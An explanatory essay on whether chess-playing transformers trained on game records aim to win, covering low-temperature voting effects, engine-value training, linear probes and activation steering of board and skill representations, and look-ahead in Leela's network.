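The best known example is ChessFormer, a transformer with 50 million weights. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of it on games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each version learned only from players rated up to a maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500 in Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo.

ChessFormer reads a game as PGN text, one character at a time. The text includes no board, rules or player ratings. The result comes after the last move, so a user can't prompt the model with a White win and have it generate the moves.

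Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which they had rated at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model had five attempts to write a legal move and lost the game if all five failed.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model did better than the best players in its data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't do better than the best players in its data at any temperature.

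### How a crowd beats its best member

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor can't outperform the best player who contributed to its training data. It plays each move as often as the contributors did on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best contributor's. If three players find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the predictor finds it 50% of the time.

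The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made the move in any position. Without that assumption, a predictor might do better. For example, if most rook endgames in the records came from players who were good at them, the predictor would play rook endgames like those players.

Lowering the temperature to near zero makes the model play whichever move was most common in the game records. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly over four errors. Only 15% of players make each error, so the model plays the best move every time, even though most players choose an error.

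The 40% figure is realistic, at least for Go. According to *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), strong amateurs chose the move preferred by KataGo, a leading Go program, in 39.5% of undecided middle-game positions. These positions had about 296 legal moves on average, so the amateurs' other choices could be spread over many different moves.

If errors are completely random, the best move can be the most common one even when only a small minority of players know it. Zhang and colleagues consider a group of specialists who each play perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others. With five specialists and 30 legal moves, the best move is played 22.7% of the time, with 20% coming from the specialist who knows it and 2.7% from the other four choosing it by chance. Every other move is played 2.7% of the time. A model that picks the most common move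 therefore plays perfectly in all five kinds of position, although each specialist plays at random in four of them.

### When the crowd shares an error

Human errors are not random, though, and the vote fails when many players make the same one, as in the 70/30 position. Suppose 40% of players choose a tempting capture that loses a piece, 30% find the best move, and 15% make each of two other errors. The table compares this position with the one where the errors were scattered.

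| Temperature | Finds the best move, scattered errors | Finds the best move, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 23% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature slightly does no harm, even with the shared error, because it also makes the rarer errors less likely. At temperatures near zero, however, the model makes the losing capture every time.

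If a game consisted only of these two kinds of position, a model would play the best move more often at a temperature near zero than at a temperature of 1, as long as more than a third of the positions had scattered errors. A model can therefore gain a lot of strength from voting and still play the wrong move wherever that move is the most popular.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the source of ChessFormer's improvement. They took 100 games that the version trained on players rated up to 1000 had played near zero temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in most positions but more than five percentage points in some. This fits their view that weak players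 do reasonably well until they make one serious blunder.

Even at the low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it seems to have become stronger mainly by avoiding bad moves.

The researchers think the version trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to outplay them because those players are less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 with such errors. As evidence, the researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in the higher-rated group's games.

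This evidence is fairly weak. It covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and some endgames. Moves would also vary less if better players agreed on the right move more often, and then voting would have less to correct but would do no harm. It may also be that a network of this size, given games without a board, can't get much beyond a rating of 1500 whatever data it is trained on.

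### Strength without an aim

Lowering the temperature raised the weakest version of ChessFormer from a rating of 1000 or less to about 1500. The temperature setting doesn't change the model's weights and contains no information about which moves win. Lowering it only makes the model play the moves it was already most likely to play more often. A model's rating can therefore rise by 500 points while its choice of move still depends on the same things.

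The players' aim of winning is still part of the explanation, since popular moves tend to be good only because the players were trying to win. If they had been trying to lose, lowering the temperature would presumably have made ChessFormer better at losing.

ChessFormer could still have an aim, since its network might also work out who is winning and use that to choose moves. But the vote is enough to explain its rating without this. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

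The effect also occurs outside chess. Lower temperatures reportedly improved the answers of several general language models, with 163 million to 7 billion weights, to questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Better records and better imitation

A more recent model learned to imitate better players and received far more training. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network of 210 million weights on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. He left out games that ended because a player ran out of time, and cut off each record once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. The training used no rewards, and the model plays without search. At each turn, a program lists the legal moves and picks the one the model scores highest.

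The model earned a rating of 1837 in 999 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. In matches of 200 games, it also beat five other public models trained only by prediction. One of these, a language model trained on chess games, books and forum posts, has 13 times as many weights but scored 13%.

The size of the network probably does not explain the third ChessFormer's low score of 11% against CHSM8. Chess-GPT, which is the same size and also reads games character by character, scored 28%. However, the two models differ in other ways besides their data.

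CHSM8 reached about 1700 within the first 5% of its training, and the other 95% added less than 150 points. Near the end, its predictions got worse while its measured playing strength stayed flat. The training loss rose from 2.86 to 2.98 and stayed there, for reasons Badanin couldn't find. Each strength check had a margin of error of about 50 points, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

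Prediction accuracy and playing strength diverged more clearly when Badanin trained models to imitate individual players. He first trained CHSM8 further on 26 million games, each with at least one player rated 2200 or more, which raised its rating to 1890. He then trained a separate copy of this model on the games of each of 14 top players, past and present. The copy trained on the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, improved the most at predicting its player's moves, but its rating also fell the most, to 1850.

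Training on a far better player's games therefore made the model slightly worse. Badanin attributes this to fitting one person's style. Another likely reason is that the copy learned Nakamura's moves without the calculation behind them. However, the drop is only 40 points, and of the other 13 copies, 12 were about as strong as the model they started from and one was marginally stronger. These models seem to have learned mostly which moves the grandmaster tends to play, whereas a model that aimed to win should have benefited from a grandmaster's games.

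### Copying moves and predicting wins

If imitation doesn't reward a model for winning moves as such, a model that learns which moves win should be stronger. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning in each position and after each legal move. They then trained transformers on three different tasks:

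- Copying: given a position, name the move that Stockfish rates highest.
- Position values: given a position, predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning.
- Move values: given a position and a legal move, predict the chance of winning after that move.

The copying model plays its most probable move. With the position-value model, a program tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest predicted chance of winning. With the move-value model, the program picks the move with the highest predicted value. In both value methods, the goal of winning comes from the rule that picks the move.

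Ruoss and colleagues had small versions of the three models, each with 9 million weights, play one another. The ratings below are relative to the copying model.

| Training task | Trained on the same one million games | Trained on the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 0 |
| Position values | +257 | +264 |
| Move values | +492 | +252 |

The move-value model's large lead in the middle column comes mostly from having more data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games give the move-value model about 30 times as many examples as the others. With 40 million examples each, the two value models were equally strong, and both were about 250 points above the copying model, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81% against it.

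When the two models had learned from the same games, the copying model chose Stockfish's top move almost as often as the position-value model, in 56.7% of test positions compared with 58.5%. But it did much worse on puzzles that require a whole sequence of correct moves, solving 66% while the position-value model solved 78%.

The loss explains at least part of this. The copying model's loss depends only on the probability it gives to the best move, so giving 40% to the second-best move is penalised as much as giving 40% to a blunder. The value models learn how bad each alternative is, so their mistakes should be milder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would close if the copying model learned from Stockfish's full ranking of the moves. Human records contain some of that information, because people play second-best moves more often than terrible ones.

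### What a rating of 2895 means

The largest model from this project has 270 million weights and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It was the move-value model, which learned Stockfish's estimates, and a program then picked the move with the highest estimate. The human games supplied only the positions, and the model never learned which moves the humans had played, so its rating doesn't show how far imitation can go, though people sometimes cite it that way.

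The model chooses good moves without searching through future moves. It can't have memorised them all, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in its training data. This weakens the argument that a predictor must play badly because it does a fixed amount of computation per move, but it doesn't show that training on human moves would teach a network the same computation.

The rating also depends heavily on the opponents. Against other programs on Lichess, the same model was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs exploit the model's occasional tactical errors more effectively, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they rarely play each other. ChessFormer's rating came from games against an engine, so it is also only roughly comparable with human ratings. If engines are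 generally harder opponents, ChessFormer may be further ahead of the players in its training data than its rating suggests.

The model occasionally drew or even lost games in which it had an overwhelming advantage. Stockfish's estimates count every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it takes three moves or thirty. Several moves therefore tie for the highest value in such positions, and the model would sometimes switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move whenever all of the model's top five moves had values above 99%.

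The rule that chose the moves in this case only maximised the predicted chance of winning, and did not favour quick wins over slow ones. A model's failure to finish off a won game is therefore poor evidence that it isn't playing to win.

### Other models that copy an engine

Zhang, Han and colleagues built ChessLLM by fine-tuning a general language model with 3 billion weights on pairs of positions and Stockfish's best moves. *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* (2025) reports a rating of 1788, with the model allowed up to ten attempts per turn to produce a legal move.

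That rating looks too high. It comes from 100 games against a Stockfish level rated between 1570 and 1720, of which ChessLLM won 30 and lost 69. The Elo formula puts a player with that result about 140 points below the opponent. ChessLLM's results against this level and two weaker ones fit a rating of about 1520 to 1550.

Adding positions from long games raised the model's rating by about 350 points. The moves were of a high standard both before and after the addition, since they all came from Stockfish. But the original data apparently contained too few of the late positions that a full game reaches, so the model had few examples to copy there.

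In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained one model on about a billion games of mixed quality, in which full-strength Stockfish played White against engines rated from 1200 to 3100. The model found Stockfish's best move 40% of the time. A network of the same size trained on single positions labelled with the best move found it just over 60% of the time. A Llama language model fine-tuned on such labelled positions found it 58% of the time and reached a rating of about 2630, roughly 500 points above the model trained on games.

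Junkin and Nathanson think the model trained on games does worse because it has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. That's plausible, but this model also had to predict the weaker engines' moves, while the others learned only from best moves. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, and each model comes from a single training run.

They also state that a model trained on games can't play better than whoever produced them, but ChessFormer is a counterexample. The vote can even improve on a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes picks one at random. Full-strength Stockfish makes few random errors that a vote could remove, so in practice the limit probably holds for models that copy it.

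### Learning results from human games

A model can learn to predict wins without a chess engine, because records of human games include the results. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) trained Allie, a transformer with 355 million weights, to do this using 91 million blitz games between people. Allie wasn't strictly trained on games alone, since most of its weights started from those of GPT-2, an early language model.

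Allie takes the players' ratings and the moves so far as input and predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Its training goes beyond ordinary next-token prediction because the loss has a separate term that compares the predicted result with the actual one at every move. Allie's predictions of who will win match the results of games about as closely as Stockfish's evaluations do.

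Allie also resigns, because the people whose games it was trained on did, and it treats resigning as one more move to predict. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the person had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the person played on. Resigning can't increase the chance of winning, so a player who cared only about winning would never do it.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues put several versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them and an earlier model. The versions used the same network but chose their moves differently. These are their performance ratings against players rated around 2500:

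| How Allie chose its moves | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| Drawn from its predictions for the opponent's rating, at temperature 1 | 2136 |
| Most probable move for a player rated 2500 | 2260 |
| Search, with the same effort on every move | 2318 |
| Search, with more effort where a person would think longer | 2528 |

Allie therefore did not play at a 2500 level when it was asked to predict the moves of a player with that rating and always played the most probable one. It did reach that level with the best form of search, which tries promising moves, uses Allie's own forecasts to judge where they lead, and spends more time on the lines that look best. This search examined about 50 continuations per move on average, while strong chess programs examine tens of thousands or more.

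The search adds a rule that favors moves leading to predicted wins, which plain move prediction lacks. It needed only what a network had already learned from human games. But the search also looks ahead, so we can't credit the whole gain to the new rule. The two forms of search used the same rule and the same average effort, but their ratings differed by 210 points, so where the effort goes clearly matters a lot.

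Search also made Allie better at predicting the moves of people rated 2300 or higher. This supports the argument that predicting strong players well requires working out what wins. It also suggests that the network hadn't fully learned to do this without search, even though it was trained to predict those players' moves.

### Games that nobody was trying to win

In all of these records, the players were trying to win. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained the same network of 86 million weights on several collections of games, including 16 million games between people, 8 million games with Stockfish as White, and 10 million games of random legal moves, in which neither side was trying to win.

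The researchers tested whether the models' moves were legal, not how well they played. On ordinary test games, the models trained on these large collections made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. A program then played White and chose legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. It forced an illegal move in 97% of attempts against the model trained on random games and in about 39% against the model trained on human games.

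Balogh and Jelasity attribute the second model's apparently better grasp of the rules to the positions it reaches. Because it was trained on human games, it puts most of its probability on a few good moves, and these tend to lead back to familiar positions. When each side began with 30 random moves, the program forced an illegal move from this model 86% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity also point out that next-token training doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Good players almost never give away a queen for nothing and never move a bishop like a knight. Training makes both moves improbable only because they rarely or never appear in the records. A model can therefore avoid blunders without evaluating them, at least in positions like those it has seen.

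Unfamiliar positions, where habit gives little guidance, are an imperfect test of whether a model aims to win, because its skill suffers there too. When Ruoss and colleagues tried a small move-value model on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The rule for choosing moves still picked the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, but the predictions were worse.

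### What the records can't separate

Training a model on game records alone is a good way to measure how well it can learn to play by imitation. It is much less useful for finding out whether the model has an aim, because in nearly all of these records the players' aim, habits and skill lead to the same moves.

Testing whether a model plays the popular move or the best move requires positions where the popular move is a mistake, like the 70/30 position. ChessFormer's 30% agreement with Stockfish doesn't distinguish the two, because it is an average over all positions, including the many where the popular move is also the best.

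We also can't use these models to study what happens when somebody asks for a win. ChessFormer has no vocabulary for such a request. A general language model is trained on chess books and arguments about good moves as well as game records, so it may be able to do things on request that it doesn't do when continuing a game.

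## What these models represent inside

Two networks can produce the same moves through different computations, so researchers also study the numbers a network computes before it outputs a move. In chess models, they have found that these numbers encode the board position, the players' strength and, in one well-known program, future moves. No study appears to have found a goal of winning in a model trained only to predict human games.

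### Reading and editing a network's activity

A transformer processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers, called its activity, for every token so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results to get a score for each possible answer, such as "white knight on f3" or "f3 is empty". Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the answer, then test the probe on other games. A linear probe can't compute a chess position from a list of moves by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has already done most of that computation.

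To find out whether the network uses what a probe can read, researchers change the activity and watch the output. The simplest way is to add a direction:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the network's activity, d is a list of numbers of the same length that represents something like "strong player", and α sets the size of the push. If the moves then become more like a stronger player's, the network probably uses that information.

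Early work of this kind used Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on random legal games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model saw only lists of moves, but the researchers could read the board position from its activity using probes, which were small neural networks. When they edited the activity to represent a different position, the model played moves that were legal in that position. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

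The same techniques gave poor results on a version trained on about 133,000 human games. That matters here because the human games, unlike the random ones, were played to win. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human version had been trained on too few games, and so studied chess, for which billions of games are available.

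### The board inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen trained two models on 16 million human games from Lichess, one with 25 million weights in 8 layers and the other with 50 million in 16. Both predict the moves one character at a time and are given no board, rules or player ratings. More than 99.5% of their moves were legal. They hadn't just memorised games, since by the tenth turn every game in a sample of 100 differed from all the games in the training data.

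For each of the 64 squares, a probe chose among 13 answers: empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece. On the larger model it was right 99.6% of the time, or about one wrong square in every four boards. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe scored 74.7%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. But these easy squares don't explain the high score. When Karvonen and other colleagues left them out in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), the probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed pieces and false alarms, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

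Karvonen then tested whether the models use this board. In 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit came from the model still moving that piece. The edit was crude, and in one example it also blurred the positions of the other pawns, but the model's moves clearly depended on the information the edit removed.

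### Why another study found the opposite

Balogh and Jelasity reached almost the opposite conclusion, that in most of the 24 models they trained, the board that a probe reads plays no causal role in the prediction. They had forced all 24 to make illegal moves.

Their main evidence comes from a second program, which steered games towards positions where the probe was most wrong. If a model picks its moves from the board the probe reads, this should often force it into illegal moves. But against the model trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction, the program forced an illegal move in only about 6% of attempts, while an opponent moving at random did so in 11%. When the program succeeded, the illegal move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too, but the model still played it.

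The likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while Karvonen's most accurate board probes read layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the smaller model:

| Layer edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves legal on the edited board | 8% | 23% | 48% | 73% | 86% | 77% | 57% | 43% |

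With no edit, the figure was 41%. Editing the last layer therefore had almost no effect, probably because the network has already computed its move by then. If Karvonen had looked only at the last layer, he might well have agreed with Balogh and Jelasity. The models also differ in size and in how they write moves, so somebody would have to edit the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models to settle this.

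The illegal moves are also consistent with Karvonen's result, because a network can use a piece's location in most positions and still get the rules wrong in unusual ones.

Balogh and Jelasity are right, though, that being able to read the board from a model's activity proves little by itself. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained similar models on checkers. The models trained on random games rarely produced a completely legal game, but probes could read the board from their activity about as well as from that of the models trained on human games.

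### The skill experiment

Karvonen also tested whether the models estimate the players' skill. He first had a probe predict White's rating from the model's activity between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, not much better than the 215 points for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data had similar ratings, so there was little difference to detect. Karvonen then had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

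To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a "high skill" direction. He added a small multiple of this direction to several layers at every character of the game, or subtracted it to make the model play worse. He chose the layers and the multiple by trial and error, keeping at least 98% of moves legal.

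Each version then played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, rated around 1300, from the normal starting position. It played another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. Draws count as half a win in these results:

| Model and start | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
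| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, the random moves lowered the larger model's rating by about 420 points, and the skill direction restored about 230 of them. The direction contains no information about the position on the board, so the ability behind those 230 points must already have been in the model.

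Karvonen's explanation, set out most fully in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, is that the model was predicting weak players. Good players don't begin a game with 20 random moves, so an accurate model should predict bad moves next. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players. Adding skill helped much less in games that began from the normal starting position. Karvonen thinks this is because the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already better than the model.

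If this is right, Chess-GPT behaves as the simulator view predicts, which is good evidence that it doesn't play to win.

### What else the direction might repair

A reader of Karvonen's first post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggested a simpler reason for the drop. Random moves might bring any two players closer to even. Karvonen checked this by having a slightly stronger level of Stockfish play the weakest one. The stronger level scored 81.2% both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, so random moves don't seem to do much to even out a game.

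A more serious possibility is that the model loses track of the board in strange positions and the skill direction helps it recover. The model probably does lose track in such positions. Balogh and Jelasity found that after 20 random moves, an opponent moving at random got their model of human games to make an illegal move in 24% of attempts, compared with 11% after familiar openings. Strong players' games may also be more orderly than weak players' games. If so, the "high skill" direction is partly a "normal game" direction, and adding it may bring the model's internal activity closer to what the later layers received in training.

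The 99.4% figure doesn't rule this out. The probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two possible outputs, so it may label anything chaotic "weak".

Subtracting skill from the normal start is more informative, because the model had no strange position to recover from. The larger model fell from 69.6% to 11.9% while still making legal moves, so the direction affects how good the moves are. But it's easier to make a model play worse than better, and pushing the activity in an unrelated direction might also have done harm. Karvonen doesn't report comparing the skill direction with random ones or checking whether it makes the board easier to read after a random opening, though both would be easy to do. Another useful test is to reach an ordinary position by an implausible route, as Nicholas Carlini did with a general language model.

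Both explanations are probably partly right. The skill direction restored only about half of the lost playing strength, and Karvonen says it's hard to know whether the model lacks the ability to recover the rest or the edit was too crude to restore it.

### Weak play with the knowledge intact

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing controls by studying Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which move a person of a given rating would play. Unlike Chess-GPT, Maia-2 gets the board and both players' ratings as input, so the researchers could change the rating and keep everything else the same. They used positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

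Jiao and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2 for 172 facts about a position, such as whether a certain piece is under attack. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and this hardly changed with the rating of the player being predicted. Maia-2 represents an attack on a piece whether it's predicting a beginner or an expert, but the rating affects whether the predicted move responds to the attack.

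The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activity into a move. They trained a separate version for each type of threat. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The new layer probably used information already in the model's activity rather than learning to solve the positions itself, because a single linear layer can only reweight that activity. The improvement also held in a stricter test. Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on activity at the highest rating, and it still found the best move 80.0% of the time when they applied it at the lowest ratings.

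They also strengthened patterns of activity associated with the relevant threat, without retraining. This raised the share of best moves at low ratings to 42.7%, while strengthening random patterns raised it to only 16.3%. Karvonen's experiment lacked this kind of control, and the result makes his explanation more believable.

Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where Maia-2 finds the best move when predicting a highly rated player, so the experiment can't reveal any ability beyond that of the strongest players the model predicts. The 172 facts concern only the current position, and the researchers leave plans that span several moves to future work.

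Even so, the study shows how a predictor can represent a threat and still play a move that doesn't address it. Maia-2 responds to a threat if a player with the given rating probably would, whereas a program built to win would respond to any threat it had detected.

### Look-ahead in Leela

The clearest evidence that a chess network represents future moves comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. Leela normally combines a network with search, but the network alone plays very well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this network with 109 million weights. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for future moves on the squares where the pieces would land.

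The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly changed each position so that the solution no longer worked, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activity on one square into the original run. When they copied the activity on the third move's landing square in a middle layer, the average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the activity on most other squares had a much smaller effect.

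They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect large enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe correctly identified the landing square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

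Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves inside the network, and large differences between types of position. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it compares where moves lead.

Leela learned this from self-play games rather than human ones. In these games, a search picks each move using the network's forecasts of who will win. The network then learns to predict how much of the search went to each move and who won the game. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier Leela network.

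The network is still trained to predict, with a loss for moves much like the next-token loss L. But the moves it predicts come from a program that searches for winning ones, so it can predict them better if it does part of the search itself. Training on human games also encourages some search, because good players calculate too, but human moves also reflect habits and oversights.

### When Leela overrides its own solution

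Even Leela's network doesn't always play the winning move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activity after each layer into the part of the network that picks the move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Many of these solutions sacrifice a piece, and about two thirds of the time the network replaced them with a quiet move.

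The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, so it wasn't the cause. The later layers increasingly favored safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Leela also has a separate output that forecasts the result. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it gave the position after the right move a better chance of winning than the position after the move the network chose. These forecasts require running the network again on each new position, so they may not be available inside the network when it picks its move. But they show that a network can have both look-ahead and a good forecast of the result and still choose a move that neither supports.

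In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found patterns inside a newer version of Leela that are active mainly when it forecasts a very good or very bad result. This is unsurprising, since its training includes predicting results. A similar pattern in a model trained only to predict moves would be much more interesting.

### Models trained on human moves

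In his first post, Karvonen thought it plausible that Chess-GPT searches through possible moves internally. But no published work appears to show that a network trained only to predict human games looks ahead, or that it chooses its moves using an estimate of the game's result.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each attention head of Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, in turn to see which layers contribute to a move. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average contribution moved steadily deeper, by a total of 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the eight-layer network. This might look like the network planning further ahead at higher ratings, as human players do when they improve.

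Litman's other results count against that reading. If the deeper layers were looking ahead, a checkmate in three moves should shift the computation more than a checkmate in one, but the two shifts were about the same. Even the model's preferred blunders moved to deeper layers as the rating rose. Like Allie, Maia-3 learned to forecast the game's result as well as the moves, so neither is a pure example of move prediction.

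Probes can read future moves from a network that has to produce only the next one. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* describes an image model trained to draw its own next move on a chessboard. Probes on its activity identified the squares of the opponent's reply and of the follow-up better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have had some success reading tokens several places ahead in ordinary language models. These probe results can't show whether the next move depends on the later ones, which would take an experiment like Jenner and colleagues'.

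Chess-GPT probably represents who is winning, but it could use this just as it uses the players' skill, to predict what kind of move comes next. For example, it could predict a risky move from a losing player without comparing each move's chances of winning.

### What would count as an aim of winning

In a model trained only on human moves, a convincing case for an internal aim would need several findings together:

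- A probe reads the expected result of each candidate move, and not just who is ahead. It has to work in positions like the 70/30 one, where the popular move loses, and it can't simply be reading which side has more pieces or which move captures something.
- Raising this estimate for one move makes the model more likely to play it. A random push of the same size doesn't.
- When the estimate for a popular move falls, the model drops the move even though people would still play it.
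- All of this still holds when the game looks like one between weak players.

The last condition matters most for distinguishing an aim from imitation. An excellent predictor of grandmasters might well compare the results of different moves, because grandmasters do. If it stopped comparing them whenever the players looked weak, the comparison would be part of its model of grandmasters.

Even a model that met all four conditions might only be predicting people who want to win. A game in which the players are clearly trying to lose would test this. If the same estimate now leads the model to choose losing moves, the aim belongs to the players it predicts, but if the model still chooses winning moves, the aim is more plausibly its own. The test can't be run on Chess-GPT, because hardly anyone in its training data was trying to lose and there is no way to indicate in its input that the players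 are.

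## Continuing a game compared with being told to win

Unlike Chess-GPT, a general language model can follow instructions, so a user can either give it an unfinished game to continue or tell it to win. If the model plays better moves in the same positions when told to win, it has chess ability that it doesn't use by default. Most of the tests date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but few people seem to have tested plain continuation on newer ones.

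### Extending a grandmaster game

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which extends a text instead of taking turns in a chat. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess and gave it each game as PGN. The headers named Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and listed the result as a draw. The moves so far came after the headers, and the model supplied the next one. It played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one, and it could beat Carlini, a casual player. Slatton (2023) put its rating at around 1800.

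Carlini argues that the model is producing the most likely continuation of the text rather than playing to win, and that its moves are usually good because most games people post online are good. His example is the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move. A player who wanted to win would ignore the joke and bring out the pieces. The model moved its own king too, as people often do when they recognise the joke.

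That reply was less foolish than it looks. It gave up the advantage White had just offered, but it left the position about even, and the headers listed Carlsen as a player and the result as a draw. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura had once both played the Bongcloud in a game they quickly drew. This context made a joke likely, and a good predictor should have continued it.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* described a longer example, from a game they played on a website that ran the same model. White walked the king from e1 to h3 in five moves, and the model copied every step with its own king, ending on h6. White then checked with a bishop and mated on move nine. The model could have stopped copying at several points, and a much weaker player who was trying to win would probably have done so.

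Carlini also describes a game in which the model gave up a rook on move 21 for an attack that didn't work. The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe would produce such a move, but so would an ordinary miscalculation. Slatton noticed that after the model blundered, it could still predict Stockfish's punishing reply. This might mean that the model represented the danger and played the move anyway, as Maia-2 does when it predicts weak players. However, the punishing reply is easier to find after the blunder has been played.

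Carlini points out that OpenAI had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so none of this is evidence about a pure predictor, although Slatton calls it a "pure completion model". The jokes show that the model still tended to imitate after this tuning, but not how it would have played without the tuning. We also can't credit its strength to pre-training alone.

### The same position with a different past

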